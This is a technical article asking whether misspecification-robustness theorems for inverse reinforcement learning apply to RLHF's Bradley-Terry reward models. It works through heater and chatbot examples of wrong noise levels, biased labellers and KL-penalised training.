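# Do robustness results for inverse reinforcement learning carry over to reinforcement learning from human feedback?

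## What the two methods infer, and what each assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways for a machine to learn what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. An IRL algorithm searches for goals that would explain a person's observed behaviour. RLHF instead learns from people choosing the better of two outputs, usually two answers from a language model. Developers have used RLHF in most well-known chatbots since ChatGPT.

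Both methods need an assumption about how what a person wants leads to the choices we observe, and that assumption is always partly wrong. For IRL, theorists have worked out in some detail which mistakes in the assumption are harmless and which ruin the result. It is not obvious how much of this theory applies to RLHF, because the theorems describe people acting, while RLHF data come from people judging.

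### The vocabulary, with a heater

Both methods borrow their terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces these terms with the example of a thermostat meant to hold a room at 70°F. The example works equally well if a person switches the heater on and off by hand.

The state is the current temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Suppose a step with the heater on warms the room by 2 degrees and a step with it off cools the room by 2. The reward function assigns a number to each step, say 1 if the room starts the step within 2 degrees of 70 and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "on below 70,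 off otherwise".

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, and the return is the sum of all the discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9 and a room at 64°F, a person who switches the heater on at once gets the room to 68°F after two steps and can keep it in the comfortable range from then on, for a return of 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. If the person waits one step before switching it on, the room reaches 68°F two steps later, and the return falls to about 6.56. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

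### Inferring a reward from actions

IRL reverses this process. The observer sees the switch go on at 64, on at 66 and off at 70, and tries to infer the unknown reward function. To do this, the observer needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's reward function produces the observed actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three such models that most IRL algorithms rely on.

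The simplest assumption is optimality, which means that the person always takes an action that maximises expected return. Under this assumption, they turn the heater on every time it is 64°F, and a single failure to do so contradicts the model.

Under the second model the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing better options with higher probability:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q⋆(s, a))

Here Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The temperature parameter β sets how reliable the person is. In the heater example, Q⋆ is 8.1 for switching the heater on and 6.56 for not doing so, so a person switches it on half the time if β = 0, about 82% of the time if β = 1, and about 99% of the time if β = 3.

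The third model is maximal causal entropy. The person picks the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γ^t · (R_t + α · H_t) ]

where R_t is the reward at step t, H_t is the entropy of the person's choice at that step (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) and α is a weight. It looks much like the Boltzmann model, with one difference. A Boltzmann-rational person may slip now but rates each option as though no slip will ever follow. In the entropy model, the person's future randomness already counts in the value of each option. When there is only one decision to make the difference vanishes, and both models reduce to P(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a)) with β = 1/α.

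### Inferring a reward from comparisons

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model generates two or more responses to each prompt x, and a labeller says which is better. Lambert reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the comparison stage and 31,000 for the final training stage of InstructGPT, whose training method it followed for ChatGPT. Some interfaces also have labellers record how strongly they prefer one response (Anthropic's early work used an 8-point scale), but the training code then discards the strength and keeps only which response they preferred.

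Next comes the reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

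A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. Training searches for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most likely, by minimising

Loss = −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ]

over all pairs of a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry probability, e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)), is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the first option in a single decision between two. The formulas used in inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore coincide in this case.

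The last stage trains the language model to score well on r. Because r is only a stand-in for what people want, developers add a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from its starting model π_ref:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses λ for the weight where much of the RLHF literature uses β. The λ is worth keeping, since β already stands for the labeller's temperature parameter and the two numbers have nothing to do with each other. For a fixed prompt the objective has an exact solution:

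π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, rearrange the objective into λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π and the second is never positive, so the best possible choice is π = π⋆.

Suppose the starting model gives response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The trained policy then gives B 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.25. A response that starts at probability zero stays there whatever its reward. Rawat describes the formula in Bayesian terms, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

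Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model by solving that formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = λ · log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ · log Z(x). The Z(x) terms cancel when this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons.

### One step or many

There are two ways to describe a language model as an agent, and the choice matters because several IRL theorems depend on discounting and the transition function.

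In the first description, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. Lambert treats this as the standard view of RLHF and notes that the response does not determine the next prompt, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and implementations usually set γ = 1. Because each episode has only one action, discounting has no effect and there are no transitions to misspecify.

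The second description treats each token, a word or piece of a word, as a separate step. Rawat points out that a response is a trajectory through token space, and that the model acts as a sequential policy whose actions are the entries of its vocabulary. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Transitions are trivial because they follow a known, deterministic rule that adds the new token to the end of the old text.

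Both descriptions fit a model that answers a question, but they fit less well when the model works as an agent, searching the web or holding a long conversation, because the search results and the user's replies come from outside the model and nobody knows their probabilities. Lambert allows for this when comparing the two settings, treating a single step as the usual case and multi-turn conversations as longer problems.

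### Who does the comparing now

The September 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes RLHF as one part of a longer post-training process. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no model of human choice. Instead, a program checks the output, for instance whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's published recipe combined the two, using checkable rewards for reasoning problems and preference-based reward models for general use. For several 2026 models, including Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, developers train separate specialist versions and then distil them into one. This probably makes it harder to trace a given behaviour back to anyone's preferences.

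Other language models also write many of the labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for Claude, a model is given two responses and a principle from a written list, and picks the response that fits the principle better. RLHF then uses those picks as it would human ones. Cost is a strong incentive. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. A newer practice replaces comparisons with checklists. A model writes a checklist for each prompt, and a judge model scores responses against it.

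It is unclear how far this has gone at the leading laboratories. NVIDIA has published recipes that mix human preferences with model feedback, but Lambert says that the balance in the latest models is unknown and that companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. He relies largely on published technical reports, and developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

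Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and model labels the reverse. Switching from human to model labels is therefore awkward for the theory, because the Bradley–Terry formula allows for labellers who sometimes pick the worse response but not for a judge who leans the same way every time. Model labels also depend on somebody turning wishes into written principles and on the judge applying those principles as intended.

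### Why the human model is always wrong

A human model is misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the data. For example, someone may like a room at 70°F but keep switching the heater off at 66°F to save money. An observer who assumes the person acts optimally, and leaves the heating bill out of the possible rewards, will conclude that the person likes 66°F. Similarly, in RLHF, a labeller may favour longer answers without meaning to, and the reward model then learns to reward length.

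More data will not help, because another month of watching the heater would only make the observer more confident in the wrong temperature. Skalse and Abate therefore work in the limit of infinite data, where there is no sampling error and any remaining error comes from the model of the human.

They do not expect anyone to build a model free of misspecification, except possibly in narrow domains, because people's behaviour depends on their preferences in too complicated a way. They cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard assumptions. Skalse's overview of this line of research, *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would amount to knowing how to build artificial general intelligence. It also lists RLHF's assumption that labels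 reflect the underlying reward, apart from some Boltzmann noise, among those at risk. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that the Boltzmann formula requires transitive preferences, so if people favour A over B and B over C, they must also favour A over C. In real comparisons, people sometimes favour C over A instead.

Theorists call a method robust, roughly, if a given error leaves the learned reward close enough to the true one, which is what matters in practice.

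### People who act and people who judge

Specialists disagree on whether RLHF and IRL are the same kind of problem. Rawat says RLHF is "not an inverse problem in the IRL sense", because the analyst learns a reward from judgements and then solves an ordinary forward problem with it, rather than trying to rationalise observed behaviour. Lambert considers the high-level problem the same and attributes the separation to implementation and focus, adding that RLHF papers seldom mention IRL.

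Lambert's view is more useful on misspecification. Fitting a reward model means taking human choices, assuming a rule that generated them, and solving for a hidden reward. A wrong rule can cause errors there just as it can in IRL. But Rawat is right that the people involved are doing something different, in specific ways.

| | IRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the behaviour | The person whose reward the algorithm infers | A language model; people only judge its responses |
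| What the algorithm observes | Actions in a sequence of states | Which of two responses a labeller prefers |
| How many people | Usually one, with one reward function | Many labellers, whose answers go into one reward model |
| Whether the options are known | The observer has to assume what the person could have done | The labeller sees both responses on a screen |
| What the reward is used for | Imitating the person, or understanding what they want | Training a new policy to score highly, under a KL penalty |

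IRL could also use more data than RLHF. It needs no labels, so any record of ordinary human behaviour could serve as data, and *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives this as a main reason for wanting IRL to work. RLHF developers have to pay people to make comparisons. But the extra data helps only if IRL can tolerate a wrong human model, because even unlimited data won't correct the errors that a wrong model causes.

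## A common test for both methods

Skalse and Abate (2023) give a precise test for whether a mistake in the model of the human is harmless. They wrote it for IRL, but much of it works equally well whether the data are actions or comparisons.

### The set-up

Start with a person's true reward function, R⋆. Some process g, which nobody knows exactly, turns it into data, so the learner observes g(R⋆). The learner has a human model f and looks for a reward function that would have produced the same data if f were right. With unlimited data it settles on some R_H for which

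f(R_H) = g(R⋆)

The human model is misspecified if f and g differ.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model. But labellers favour long answers, and they judge B, the long one, as though its reward were 1.5 higher. They then prefer B to A 62% of the time, A to C 88% of the time and B to C 92% of the time. The learner fits rewards of 2, 2.5 and 0, which match these percentages perfectly but rank B above A, the best answer.

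R_H only has to be close enough to R⋆ for its purpose. Skalse and Abate use two standards. The weaker one requires R_H and R⋆ to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to have the same policy order. If the learner had found rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, it would meet the weaker standard, because A is still the best answer. It would fail the stricter one, because the order of some other policies changes. Under the true rewards, always giving B (worth 1) is better than giving A 40% of the time and C 60% (worth 0.8). Under the learned rewards, always giving B is worse, because it is worth only 0.5 and the mixture is still worth 0.8.

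The stricter standard is safer for RLHF because the KL penalty stops the policy from reaching the optimum. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the whole order of policies matters because practical training algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for some function Φ of the state. The third, redistribution over next states, changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. For example, if the heater from the previous section lights only half the time, a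 reward of 1 when it lights and 0 when it doesn't is equivalent to a reward of 0.5 in both cases.

In single-step RLHF, there is no next state over which to redistribute reward, and potential shaping only adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. Two reward models therefore have the same policy order if they differ only by a constant for each prompt and one positive scale factor shared by all prompts.

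### The definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are equivalent by the chosen standard.
2. Any data that g can produce, f can also produce under some reward function.
3. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition is the most important, since it guarantees that a learner who assumes f and receives data from g still learns an acceptable reward. The second is the image condition (the image of a function is the set of outputs it can produce). The third requires that the learner would succeed if its model were right. Without it, a bad model could pass the test just because the true process happened to avoid the cases where the model fails. The fourth only ensures that the model is misspecified.

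This definition is demanding because the first condition has to hold for every possible reward function, including ones that no learner would ever propose. Real reward models are neural networks, which fit some functions far more readily than others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that such a bias makes no difference when the standard is equivalence. Condition 3 means that all the reward functions that fit equally well are equivalent, so it does not matter which one the learner picks.

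The positive results still hold if some reward functions are ruled out in advance for both the person and the learner, but a negative result may no longer hold if all its counterexamples were among the excluded functions.

### Two lemmas

Checking the four conditions directly for every conceivable g would be hopeless. Lemma 2.2 of the 2023 paper replaces this with a recipe. If f meets condition 3, then f is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and

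g = f ∘ t

where t is a rule that turns every reward function into an equivalent one. In words, an error is harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function.

To prove this, first suppose g = f ∘ t. The learner then observes f(t(R⋆)) and finds an R_H with f(R_H) = f(t(R⋆)). By condition 3, R_H is equivalent to t(R⋆), which is equivalent to R⋆. Now suppose instead that f is robust to g. By the image condition, for each R there is some reward function t(R) with f(t(R)) = g(R). By condition 1, t(R) is equivalent to R.

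A labeller who is twice as decisive as the model assumes behaves like a Bradley–Terry labeller whose rewards have all doubled. Doubling preserves the policy order, so this error is harmless. The labeller who is biased towards long answers also behaves like a Bradley–Terry labeller with different rewards, but here t adds 1.5 to B, which changes the order.

Lemma 2.1 concerns data that are simplified before the learner receives them. For any simplification h, if f is not robust to g and the image condition holds, then h ∘ f is not robust to h ∘ g. This is because a wrong reward function that fits the detailed data, so that f(R₁) = g(R₂), also fits the simplified data, since h(f(R₁)) = h(g(R₂)). RLHF simplifies its data in this way when it discards the strength of labellers' preferences. If a wrong model of the detailed ratings would lead to a bad reward, discarding this information cannot prevent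 it.

### Why the definitions cover comparisons and the theorems do not

Skalse and Abate define f as a "reward object", meaning any function that takes a reward function as its input. Its output could be a policy, but it could also be a ranking of trajectories or a table of probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model takes a reward function and produces a table of probabilities, so it is a reward object and both lemmas apply to it directly.

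The best-known results of the 2023 paper are less general. Theorems 3.1 to 3.4 list the errors that the Boltzmann-rational, optimal and maximal causal entropy models tolerate, and in each case f produces a policy. Replacing f with the Bradley–Terry model requires applying Lemma 2.2 again, and the tolerated errors may differ.

In the long 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate use comparisons between trajectories as their worked example of a data source, and they suggest using their tools to analyse other kinds of reward learning. But they say their analysis focuses mainly on the three standard IRL models. Their conference paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), defines robustness for policies only. Any claim about comparisons below that goes beyond the published theorems is therefore a deduction from the general definitions and lemmas.

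### Measuring how wrong a reward is

Under both standards, two reward functions are either equivalent or not. A reward model that slightly misjudges one rare answer fails the policy-order test, and so does one that gets everything backwards. Skalse and Abate need a distance between reward functions to separate small errors from large ones.

Straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, does not reliably show how differently two reward functions order policies. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 produces a large distance even though the policy order stays the same. The distance is tiny when rewards of 0.01 and 0 are swapped, yet the swap reverses the order.

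The STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison") avoids this by removing the irrelevant differences first. The version that Skalse and Abate use has three steps:

1. Among all the reward functions that differ from R by potential shaping and redistribution, take the one closest to zero in straight-line distance.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

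For a single prompt, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. The true rewards 2, 1, 0 become 1, 0, −1, and the learned rewards 2, 2.5, 0 become 0.5, 1, −1.5. After the second step, the two sets become roughly (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.27, 0.53, −0.80), and half the distance between them is 0.35.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Straight-line distance from 2, 1, 0 | STARC distance | Effect |
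|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.1 | 0 | Same policy order |
| 2, 2.5, 0 | 1.5 | 0.35 | B wrongly comes first |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2.8 | 1 | Order reversed |

By straight-line distance, the harmless error in the first row looks by far the worst.

The main argument for STARC is that it limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Suppose training moves the policy from π₁ to π₂, and the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. In the long paper, Skalse and Abate prove that

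true reward lost ≤ U · (best − worst) · d

where d is the STARC distance, "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest expected true rewards that any policy can get, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. They also prove a bound in the other direction. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least L · (best − worst) · d, with another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

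Because of these constants, the distance can't be read as the percentage of reward lost. In the example, d is 0.35, but a policy that switches from A to B loses half of the available range.

We can use a distance to relax the definition of robustness. ε-robustness replaces "equivalent" in conditions 1 and 3 with "at most ε apart". With the STARC distance, setting ε to 0 gives back the policy-order standard. For larger ε, some properties of the original definition can fail, including symmetry between two models that can produce exactly the same data. Under the original definition, if a learner can safely assume one such model while the other is true, it can also safely do the reverse.

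The recipe in Lemma 2.2 still works provided that two reward functions are at distance 0 whenever they produce the same data under f. The Bradley–Terry model passes this test in single-step RLHF, where it leaves only a constant per prompt undetermined.

### What each kind of data leaves hidden

Condition 3 depends on the model's invariances, which are the changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged. Skalse and colleagues worked these out for many kinds of data, assuming a correct human model and unlimited data.

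| What the learner observes | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over next states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of full trajectories | All of the above for full trajectories; positive scaling; possibly more |

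"Noisy" here means Boltzmann noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine all rewards except those for things that cannot happen (Theorem 3.8). But this result assumes that people can compare any two fragments, including a single step with an empty fragment. Labellers in RLHF normally see two complete answers, so the result for full trajectories (Theorem 3.9) is closer to practice.

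Full trajectories reveal less because shaping terms cancel along the way. Summing the discounted terms γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) over a whole trajectory leaves only −Φ(starting state). This remainder is the same for any two trajectories that start in the same state, so it doesn't affect their comparison. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. These comparisons would reveal any differences in Φ between those states, so the shaping is undetectable only if Φ is the same in all of them.

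In RLHF, the two answers being compared almost always share a prompt. Φ can therefore differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the comparisons, so they leave more of the reward undetermined than Theorem 3.9 would suggest. This extra ambiguity is harmless because the policy does not choose its prompts, so a bonus that depends only on the prompt cannot change how policies rank.

The same reasoning applies if we treat each token as a separate step. A comparison of whole answers does not show how the reward is divided among the tokens. But with γ = 1, any two ways of dividing an answer's total reward among its tokens differ only by potential shaping, so they give the same policy order.

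For an ordinary chatbot, then, comparisons reveal nothing of substance that Boltzmann-rational behaviour doesn't. If the human model is correct, either is enough to recover the policy order. Comparisons reveal more when outcomes depend partly on chance. For example, if a language model searches the web, a labeller can compare two transcripts in which it took the same actions but got different search results. The labeller's preference reveals how they value each result separately, whereas behaviour reveals only the average value.

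### Why noise helps

Surprisingly, the comparisons in the table that contain errors reveal more than those that don't. A labeller who never makes a mistake tells us only that A beats B and B beats C. A Bradley–Terry labeller makes more mistakes when two answers are close, so the error rate also shows how large the gap in reward is. If the labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the gaps are 1 and 3, and we can write the rewards as 4, 3 and 0. If the percentages are swapped, the rewards are 4, 1 and 0.

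The difference matters when a policy is random, as a language model's usually is. Suppose one policy always gives B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. The first policy is better in the first case, by 3 to 2, but the second is better in the second case, by 2 to 1. A perfect labeller would rank the three answers identically in both cases, so nobody could recover the order of the policies from that ranking.

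Skalse and colleagues warn that this benefit depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of human error would not reveal the gaps in this way. The benefit also depends on unlimited data, since people would have to judge the same pair many times before the percentages became clear. RLHF needs the sizes of the gaps, and these come from the assumed form of the noise, which is the part of the human model we have least reason to trust.

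Extra information does have a second use, because it gives the human model room for error. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates no misspecification at all if it reveals exactly what the chosen standard requires and nothing more. If it reveals something extra, then an error that affects only the extra part is harmless. For Bradley–Terry comparisons of single answers, the extra part is the overall scale of the rewards, which the policy order does not need. (The paper's own comment on this result is that less ambiguous data models are less robust. This looks like a slip, because the proof and the explanation that follows it both point the other way.)

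### When no reward fits the data

The image condition requires that some reward function could have produced the observed data under the assumed model. IRL and RLHF differ sharply here.

As Skalse and Abate note, the Boltzmann-rational model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability. To construct a suitable reward function, start from the observed probabilities π(a | s) and set

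Q(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s)

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. A Boltzmann-rational person with reward R would then behave exactly as observed. Suppose the person who saves money by switching the heater off at 66°F does so 80% of the time. With β = 1, the observer infers that "off" is worth log 4, or about 1.39, more than "on" at that temperature, and the formula supplies a reward function to match. However long the observer watches, nothing in the record of the switch will reveal that the human model is wrong.

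Counting free parameters shows how RLHF differs. When a person chooses among 10 actions in a single state, there are 9 free probabilities, because the ten must add up to 1. The model also has 9 free scores, because adding a constant to all ten changes nothing, so there is always a solution. When labellers compare 10 responses to one prompt in pairs, the Bradley–Terry model still has 9 free scores, but there are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, each with its own probability. Under the model, any 9 of these probabilities that link all ten responses determine the other 36.

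The link between them is that log-odds add up:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, any reward function that fits those figures predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no reward function fits all three. Only a tiny fraction of the possible tables of 45 probabilities obey this rule throughout, so an arbitrary error in the human model will almost certainly break it. The same kind of error that goes unnoticed in IRL can therefore be detectable in RLHF.

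The test cannot detect a consistent bias, which is probably the more dangerous kind. The labeller who favours long answers passes with a perfect score, because the test cannot distinguish a fixed bonus for B from a higher reward for B. Lemma 2.2 shows that whenever the image condition holds, we can write g as f ∘ t for some rule t. A good fit shows only that such a rule exists. For the bias to be harmless, t must also preserve the policy order.

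Checking the rule also takes at least three responses to the same prompt and several judgements of each pair. With only two responses, there is one probability to match and one gap between scores to adjust, so the model always fits. Even with enough data, a poor fit may have another cause, because one neural network scores the responses to every prompt and may be unable to match them all.

In IRL, the observed behaviour can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour will soon see a contradiction, and one who allows only certain reward functions, such as those that depend on temperature alone, may see one too.

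Skalse and Abate include the image condition because what happens without it depends on the learning algorithm. They consider one mild violation, a person who never takes some action, and expect most sensible algorithms to treat the action as rare. RLHF training also still produces a reward model when the condition fails, returning whichever scores fit best. A loss well above zero doesn't show that the condition has failed, because noisy labellers would produce one even if the human model were perfect. To notice the problem, a developer has to compare the predicted percentages with how often labellers chose each response.

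## The wrong level of noise in people's choices

A wrong value of β is about the mildest error a human model can contain, because the model is wrong only about how often people make mistakes. This error leaves the policy order intact in both IRL and RLHF, but in RLHF the KL penalty makes the trained policy depend on more than that order.

### What IRL tolerates

Suppose the person at the heater has β = 3 and the learner assumes β = 1. Tripling β has the same effect on behaviour as tripling every reward, so the learner infers a reward function that is three times too large but still ranks all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choices will rank policies correctly despite any such error in β, and that no other error preserves the ranking (Theorem 3.2). The true β may depend on the reward function, so people who care more about the temperature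 can also be more careful, but β must be the same in every state.

If the learner only needs the optimal policies, a much wider range of behaviour is acceptable. Theorem 3.1 covers anyone who gives every action some probability and takes the best action most often (or the best actions equally often, if several tie). The learner treats the most frequent action as the most valuable, which is correct under this condition. For example, someone who runs the heater with β = 3 by day and β = 0.5 when half asleep at night falls under Theorem 3.1 but not Theorem 3.2.

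A learner that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no departure from it (Theorem 3.3). If the person once leaves the heater off at 64°F by mistake, the learner must infer that "on" and "off" are equally good there. Even a flawless person's actions would not reveal the policy order, because they show only which option is best. In the long 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate note one exception, a single state with two actions, where knowing the better action determines the whole order.

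### The same result for comparisons

Skalse and Abate do not derive the equivalent theorem for comparisons, but it follows quickly from Lemma 2.2 of *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning. By that lemma, the best-fitting gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference. Suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(β · (r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂))), and the learner assumes β = 1. The log-odds are then β times the true gap, so the learned reward is β · r⋆ plus a constant for each prompt, and the order of policies does not change.

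In single-step RLHF, rescaling the reward and adding a constant for each prompt are the only changes that preserve the policy order. The constant doesn't affect comparisons, so by Lemma 2.2, a wrong β is the only error that the Bradley–Terry model is robust to under the policy-order standard, as in Theorem 3.2.

This is probably not a coincidence. Skalse and Abate prove that if a continuous model of behaviour does not depend on the scale of the reward, it must predict the same behaviour for every reward function. Shrinking any reward function towards zero leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so by continuity that behaviour must be the same as the behaviour predicted for zero reward. The same argument applies to labellers. If their error rates vary continuously with the reward, their choices must reveal its scale, and this extra information is what makes it possible to get β wrong.

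### The KL penalty brings the scale back

The policy order does not depend on the scale of the reward, but the policy that RLHF produces does. Putting the learned reward into the formula for the trained policy gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(β · r⋆(x, y) / λ)

Only the ratio of β to λ matters, so labellers who are twice as decisive as the learner assumes have the same effect as halving λ. For example, suppose a prompt has two responses with equal starting probabilities and a true reward gap of 1, λ is 0.5, and the learner assumes β = 1.

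| Labellers' real β | How often they prefer the better response | Learned gap | How often the trained policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 98% |

In the last row, the policy gives the better response 98% of the time instead of 88%, which is an improvement on this prompt. But the penalty is effectively half as strong as the developer intended, so the policy moves further from its starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.60 instead of 0.33.

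A constant error in β probably does little damage in practice, because nobody has an independent unit for measuring r⋆.

A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the one that works best corrects for β without knowing it. Another solution is to replace the penalty with a cap on the divergence from the starting model and maximise reward within it, as Kallus (2025) does in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*. Under a fixed cap, the scale of the reward does not change the resulting model. With a cap of 0.33, all three rows of the table would end at 88%.

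### Noise that differs between prompts

Labellers can spot a wrong capital city more reliably than a subtle flaw in a contract, so β probably varies from prompt to prompt. The learned reward is then β(x) · r⋆(x, y) plus a constant for each prompt. Responses to the same prompt stay in the right order, but the trade-offs between prompts change.

Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the easy one, β = 3 and the true reward gap between two responses is 1. On the hard one, β = 0.5 and the true gap is 2. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 3 and 1. It therefore ranks a policy that picks the better response only on the easy prompt above one that does so only on the hard prompt, although the second policy has the higher true reward.

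The same error occurs in KL-penalised training. With λ = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the better response 99.8% of the time on the easy prompt and 88% on the hard one. With the correct β for each prompt, the figures would be 88% and 98%. Training shifts the policy most on the prompts where labellers are surest, which may not be the prompts where the answer matters most. No single λ corrects the policy on both prompts.

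The prompt corresponds to the state here, so this case is like the earlier example of the sleepy person at the heater. The best choice in each state is preserved, as in Theorem 3.1, but the order of policies is not. Because β is constant within each prompt, the log-odds still add up and the image condition holds, so comparisons within a prompt cannot reveal the problem.

Comparing responses to different prompts might help. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tried this with simulated labellers and got better reward models, especially when the responses to a single prompt were of similar quality. They attribute the gain to larger differences in reward between the compared responses, which make labelling mistakes rarer. But their simulated labeller was a reward model, which scores every response on one scale. It is less clear that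 a person can judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer about tax.

### A noise curve of the wrong shape

The logistic curve is an assumption too. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each labeller adds a personal bias to the reward of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The result is the Bradley–Terry model if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, or Thurstone's older model if they follow a normal distribution.

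Differences in labellers' reliability also change the shape of the curve. Suppose a fifth of all labels come from people who click at random, and the rest from Bradley–Terry labellers with β = 1. However large the reward gap, the better response is chosen at most 90% of the time. With a true gap of 4, it is chosen 89% of the time instead of 98%, and the learner infers a gap of about 2.

The fitted scores still put the responses in the right order if labellers compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response equals the observed number, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate. As long as larger gaps in true reward mean clearer preferences, a better response has a higher win rate against every opponent, and so a higher average. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead fits the scores to the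 log-odds by least squares, weighting all pairs equally. The same reasoning shows that this also preserves the order. Both methods still get the sizes of the gaps between scores wrong, so they may not preserve the order of policies.

Uneven sampling can even put the responses in the wrong order. Suppose the labellers just described see four responses to a prompt, A, B, C and D, but compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. They prefer the first of each pair 89%, 75% and 75% of the time.

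| Response | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.05 |
| B | 3 | 2.24 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

B overtakes A because random clicks shrink one large gap more than they shrink two medium ones. The learned rewards match all three percentages exactly, so the error can't be detected from the data.

Real RLHF data are sparser still. Sun and colleagues point out that labellers typically compare each response only once. By contrast, Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of just 130 models. A reward model has to generalise from similar text, so its ranking of two responses that nobody compared depends on the network as well as the noise curve.

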